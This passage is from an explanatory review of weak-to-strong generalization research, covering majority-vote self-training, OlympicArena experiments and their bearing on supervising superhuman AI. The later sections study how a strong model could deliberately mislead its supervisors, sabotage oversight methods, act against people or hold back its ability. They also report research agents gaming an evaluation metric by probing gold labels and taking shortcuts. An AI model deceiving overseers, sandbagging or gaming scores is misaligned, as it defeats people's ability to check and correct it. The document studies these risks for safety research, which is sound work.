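The last row gives a fairer ceiling, which Stage II lacks. Training with the model's own votes came within a point of it on both datasets. Gold answers still played a small part, because the team used them on about 800 held-out problems from each dataset to choose its settings and decide which version of the model to keep.

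This success is consistent with the failed test with Llama2-70b because the conditions differed. Prasad's team started from a model that nobody had fine-tuned, so the votes could bring out ability that Stage I had already brought out in Llama2-70b. Their second round, which began with a trained model as the failed test did, added only 2.9 points on GSM8K. Their loss combines DPO with a fine-tuning term like ORPO's, and their extra samples at a higher temperature supplied more varied solutions to reject. They also gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in votes, but this explains little of the improvement, since equal weights lowered the scores by only about 1 to 2.5 points. The failed test shows that plain DPO on self-generated pairs added nothing after Stage I, but a different loss might have helped.

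### When majority votes fail as labels

Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of vote repeatedly. The model samples several answers to a question, and those that match the majority earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely before the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, maximizing this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If this result fully described training, voting could make a model more consistent but never correct a wrong majority.

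Models trained on many questions at once do better than this. Before training, the majority vote of Prasad's Llama 3 8B was right on 51.8% of GSM8K problems. After one round of training, a single answer was right 61.0% of the time. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's output on that question. Correct labels tend to push the model in the same direction, while wrong labels that push in unrelated directions mostly cancel out.

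On five models, they found that the expected change under majority-vote rewards pointed in the same direction as the change under gold rewards, within measurement error. They then deliberately corrupted the gold rewards and found that errors did more harm when they followed a common rule. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged. Reversing the same share by marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right cut the cosine between the two directions from 1 to 0.29, where 0 means unrelated.

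Gold answers still produced better results than majority votes in a full training run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, for 20 steps and then took a majority vote over 64 answers to each of 500 MATH problems. The vote's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards.

Systematic errors are a particular risk in Stage II. If the weak model often skips a condition such as "twice", and the strong model learns to do the same in Stage I, the majority answer will be wrong in the same way on many questions. The 0.6 threshold would not catch these errors, since a consistent mistake produces high confidence. Yang's team did not test for them.

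Longer training also risks teaching the model to agree with itself instead of solving the problem. Many of these experiments rescale the rewards within each group of samples. If nine of ten answers agree, each of the nine gets a weight of about +0.33 and the tenth gets −3. If only the tenth is correct, the update pushes hardest against it. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that this imbalance grows without limit as the majority approaches 100%, and notes that a model could also maximize agreement by putting the same symbol in every answer box. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) extends the analysis across questions and concludes that the model ends up giving the same answer to every question. To prevent this, it updates the model only on its reasoning, not on the final answer.

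More training questions do not necessarily help. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. In its own experiments, removing the direction shared by the questions' updates prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. These findings are compatible with the encouraging results from Wilson's team, whose runs were short. Stage II is less exposed to this kind of collapse because it labels the questions once, trains on each pair once and then stops.

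Whether voting helps also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority-vote rewards on Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 training problems. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved and kept their gains. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single response.

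They traced the difference to whether a model's written steps support its answer, as judged by another language model. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, but more of its correct answers came with reasoning that did not justify them. Yang and colleagues chose their Stage I model for its variety. By this account, varied solutions help only if their reasoning is sound, and many of the solutions used in Stage I contained faulty steps.

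Rahman and colleagues did get a small Llama model to learn from majority votes. They first gave it additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on long worked solutions to about 43,500 problems. Fine-tuning on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not work. But they kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so their method requires the correct answers that majority voting was meant to replace.

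## Whether the method shows how to supervise systems more capable than people

Yang and colleagues present their experiments as practice for supervising superintelligent AI. As in the OpenAI study, the weak model stands in for people and the strong model for a future system. The researchers hope this kind of training will eventually help language models with problems in mathematics and physics that nobody can solve today, though they acknowledge that a future system may behave differently from a Llama model. The experiments support that hope only if four things are true.

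1. A small model resembles a human supervisor in the ways that matter.
2. The method works without correct answers.
3. It keeps working on harder tasks.
4. Getting better answers out of a system helps people to oversee it.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" in two ways. The broad use, as in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), covers the whole problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably judge. In this sense, Yang's experiment is a small-scale model of the problem, and the two-stage method is one attempt to solve it.

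In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) distinguish weak-to-strong generalization from scalable oversight in the narrow sense, which covers only methods that strengthen the supervisor. For example, a developer might let a human rater ask the AI to criticize its own replies, or make two copies of it argue with each other. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor as weak as before and tries to make the strong model learn the right thing from flawed supervision. Yang's method is a form of weak-to-strong generalization, since neither stage makes Llama2-7b a better judge of mathematics. Developers could combine the two approaches, for example by letting raters use the model's critiques and then training only on the comparisons the raters felt confident about.

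### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues concede that their setup may be easier than the real problem in two respects. One is that a future system that has learned from human text may be very good at predicting what people think and say, so if people train it on flawed judgements, it could reproduce them. Llama2-70b had no comparable practice at predicting Llama2-7b's mistakes.

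The pretraining text probably contained many of the test tasks in some form, but human text would not contain superhuman abilities. A model would have to acquire those in another way, such as reinforcement learning, and they could be harder to elicit. To test whether elicitation works when the model never saw the task in pretraining, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a simple classifier built on DINO, a model that had learned from pictures without labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was between about 40% and 60%, so elicitation can work in that case.

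Stage I may still work less well on problems unlike anything in the pretraining text, because it uses prompting to obtain the strong model's own solutions. Burns and colleagues conjecture that seeing a task in pretraining helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, and worked solutions to school mathematics are common on the web.

A more basic difficulty is that people are not small language models, as Jan Leike, who worked on the OpenAI study and later moved to Anthropic, acknowledges in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The experiments therefore support conclusions about people only by analogy. But he also describes a result that carried over from small models to people. His team at OpenAI trained one model to solve grade-school problems correctly and another to solve them incorrectly, and rewarded both for convincing a small verifier that they were right.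 As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions.

This is encouraging, but the small model in that experiment stood in for a person who checks solutions, while Yang's weak model stands in for a person who writes them. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which people label examples outside their expertise.

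### Correct answers in the weak model's training

The strong model is never given the correct answers, but the weak model was trained on 6,000 or 7,000 of them, much as a person comes to a task with some education. Radhakrishnan and colleagues accept such training as a way to make a small model stand in for a person, as long as no other model in the experiment trains on correct answers of the same kind.

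That defence works best for problems people can already solve. The weak model learned from correct answers to questions in the same collection as the ones it later supervised. A mathematician supervising an AI on unsolved problems would have learned only from solved ones, which may be easier or different in other ways.

A method from September 2026 relies on correct answers openly. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, train the strong model by reinforcement learning, using a program that checks its answers. The weak model has already had the same kind of training, and its role is to speed up the strong model's. At each token, the team compares the weak model's preferences for the next token before and after its own training. The difference gives a direction $d$, scaled to length 1. If $g$ is the update that the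 checker's verdict calls for, the strong model receives

$$\tilde{g} = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

With $\lambda$ at its usual value of 0.5, the formula increases the part of the update along $d$ by half and leaves the rest unchanged. It also strengthens moves away from the weak model's preferences when the checker favours them, so the student can diverge from the weak model.

In one test, a teacher with 4 billion weights scored 38.7% on four sets of competition problems. A student with 8 billion weights averaged 51.9% during training, compared with 39.4% when trained with the checker alone. Across the tasks, students needed 33% to 67% fewer updates to reach their teacher's level.

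But when $g$ is zero, so is $\tilde{g}$. This happens when the checker marks all the sampled answers to a question the same way, for instance because they are all wrong. Park and colleagues ran into this problem with a student that was smaller than its teacher and gave mostly invalid answers to logic puzzles. That student stayed below 20%, while one trained simply to match the teacher reached 40.5%.

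Park and colleagues want to make training cheaper, so their results do not contradict Yang's. But in their design, the supervision comes from the correct answers, and the weak model only helps the student learn from them sooner. The design does not help with tasks where nobody can check the answer, which are the tasks that weak-to-strong learning is supposed to address.

### A harder test with OlympicArena

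Yang and colleagues ran one experiment that they consider closer to future conditions. Llama3-70b had needed little more than a good prompt on GSM8K and MATH, so they chose a harder collection, *OlympicArena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared after the model's release. It contains 11,163 problems from 62 competitions in seven subjects, and Yang, Ma and Liu were among its co-authors. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, solved 39.97% of the problems overall and 28.67% of those in mathematics.

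Yang's team used the English questions, leaving out programming tasks and questions that needed an expert to mark them. This left 6,020 training questions without answers and 313 test questions with answers. The supervisor was Llama3-8b-instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The team did not train it further on these questions, so the experiment avoids the most direct use of correct answers, although Meta's training presumably included correct solutions to other problems.

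| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct out of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct (weak floor) | 11.82 | 37 |
| Llama3-70b, prompted with four weak solutions | 8.63 | 27 |
| Full weak fine-tuning | 12.46 | 39 |
| Stage I, trained on weak solutions | 13.10 | 41 |
| Stage I, trained on own solutions | 11.50 | 36 |
| Stage I, trained on both | 11.82 | 37 |
| Stage II | 15.65 | 49 |

The Stage I scores are from the second round. The Stage II model beat full weak fine-tuning by 3.19 points, or ten problems. If the Stage II model solved 30 problems that the other model missed, and missed 20 that the other solved, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The team reports no strong ceiling for this experiment, so there is no PGR.

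Stage I did little here, as the copy trained on both kinds of solution solved exactly as many problems as its supervisor. In the first round, the filter kept 746 of the 6,020 questions. If the prompted strong model did as well on the 6,020 questions as on the test, it solved about 520, so at least 30% of the 746 agreed answers were wrong.

The prompted strong model also initially performed worse than the assistant supervising it, so at first it was "strong" only in size. Some of its later improvement may come from adopting the assistant's way of answering questions, although that alone would not make it better than the assistant.

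Images that the Llama 3 models could not see probably added noise. The benchmark has 4,960 problems with images, and only 4,109 of all its problems are in Chinese, so at least 851 English questions have images. Yang's team removed only 721 of the 7,054 English questions, so some of the remaining ones must have had images.

The OlympicArena questions have correct answers, although Yang and colleagues describe the dataset as having no definitive ones. Huang and colleagues kept the answers to the official test set private. People wrote these questions for other people to solve in competitions, so the experiment does not test the method on questions beyond human competence. It shows at most that the method can help on questions that are hard for the models.

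### Judging work instead of solving problems

Overseeing an AI system mostly means judging its work. In Leike's examples, a supervisor might have to decide which of two replies is better, whether a statement is true, or whether an agent harmed somebody during a long series of actions. Each of these questions has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it is in mathematics.

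Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are independent. If they give the same wrong answer in 6% of the cases where both are wrong, as in the earlier GSM8K example, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. On a yes/no question, it is right only 78% of the time.

Other methods may do better on such questions, and in 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to look for them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a vague research direction each, a place to run experiments and a forum for sharing results. A server calculated the PGR of each submission. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of task on which plain fine-tuning had recovered only about 10% of the gap in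 the OpenAI study.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Like Stage II, one of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, uses the strong model to correct the weak model's labels. It uses signs such as the weak model's uncertainty and the strong model's disagreement to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. It then combines this estimate with the strong model's preference and trains on the result.

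The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could test as many submissions as they liked against the gold labels. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time to find the right label. On a task that nobody can evaluate, the agents would have no PGR to guide their search.

Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and gained 0.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude.

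In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong model always to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified this as a shortcut, yet Stage II relies on the same regularity for its labels. Wen's task was to judge whether a given solution was correct, and counting answers avoids that judgment. Stage II aims to make the strong model better at solving problems, and it counts answers that the model worked out itself, so the count reflects the model's ability. Even so, the shortcut shows that counting can often find the right answer in mathematics without any supervisor. Counting final answers does not help decide which of two chat replies is better or whether a program is safe to run.

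### Shared errors and deliberate deception

Neither stage can expose an error that both models consistently make. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. In 180 weak-to-strong training runs, the strong model gained more on tasks where its answers were less like its supervisor's. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, future models will gain less from training on one another's answers and will share more errors.

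A human supervisor might have an advantage here, because people and language models have different strengths. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about the OpenAI study, Leike (2023) points out that GPT-4 would beat anyone at trivia but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. But language models learn from human writing and may pick up people's misconceptions.

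A strong model that misled its supervisors on purpose would be a more serious problem. If it gave the same wrong answer in all ten Stage II samples, a correct solution from the weak model would become the rejected response. Training would then push the strong model away from the correct answer. The weak model could not prevent this, because in Stage II the strong model's answers determine whether the weak model's solutions count as correct.

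Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose a test for this in which one team trains copies of the strong model to sabotage an oversight method, and another has to show that the method still works. They consider the test too harsh for some weak-to-strong techniques, but they say it is unclear how anyone could become confident that such techniques work on a scheming model.

Leike's 2023 post calls using these techniques on tasks nobody can check a "leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model would probably detect when people were doing this, and that would be a natural time for it to act against them. Leike prefers to use weak-to-strong training as one check among many, for example by comparing a model's claims with those of a copy trained this way on human labels.

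In his 2024 talk, Leike argued that solving elicitation would also solve much of the problem of deception. Developers use models to grade and monitor other models, and a monitor that used its full ability would catch more bad behaviour, if that behaviour is easier to detect than to produce. A model that put all its ability into the assigned task would have none left for plotting, though Leike concedes that it could still wait for a later chance to act. Developers could also train a model to deceive them, elicit its full ability to deceive, and test whether their defences catch it.

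Training a deceptive model on purpose is the most convincing of these ideas, because the developers know in advance what they are looking for. The hoped-for better monitors and fully occupied models depend on knowing when a model is doing its best. Yang and colleagues could estimate this on GSM8K by comparing their results with those of a model trained on gold solutions. Without correct answers to compare against, developers may be unable to tell a model that is holding back from one that has reached its limit.
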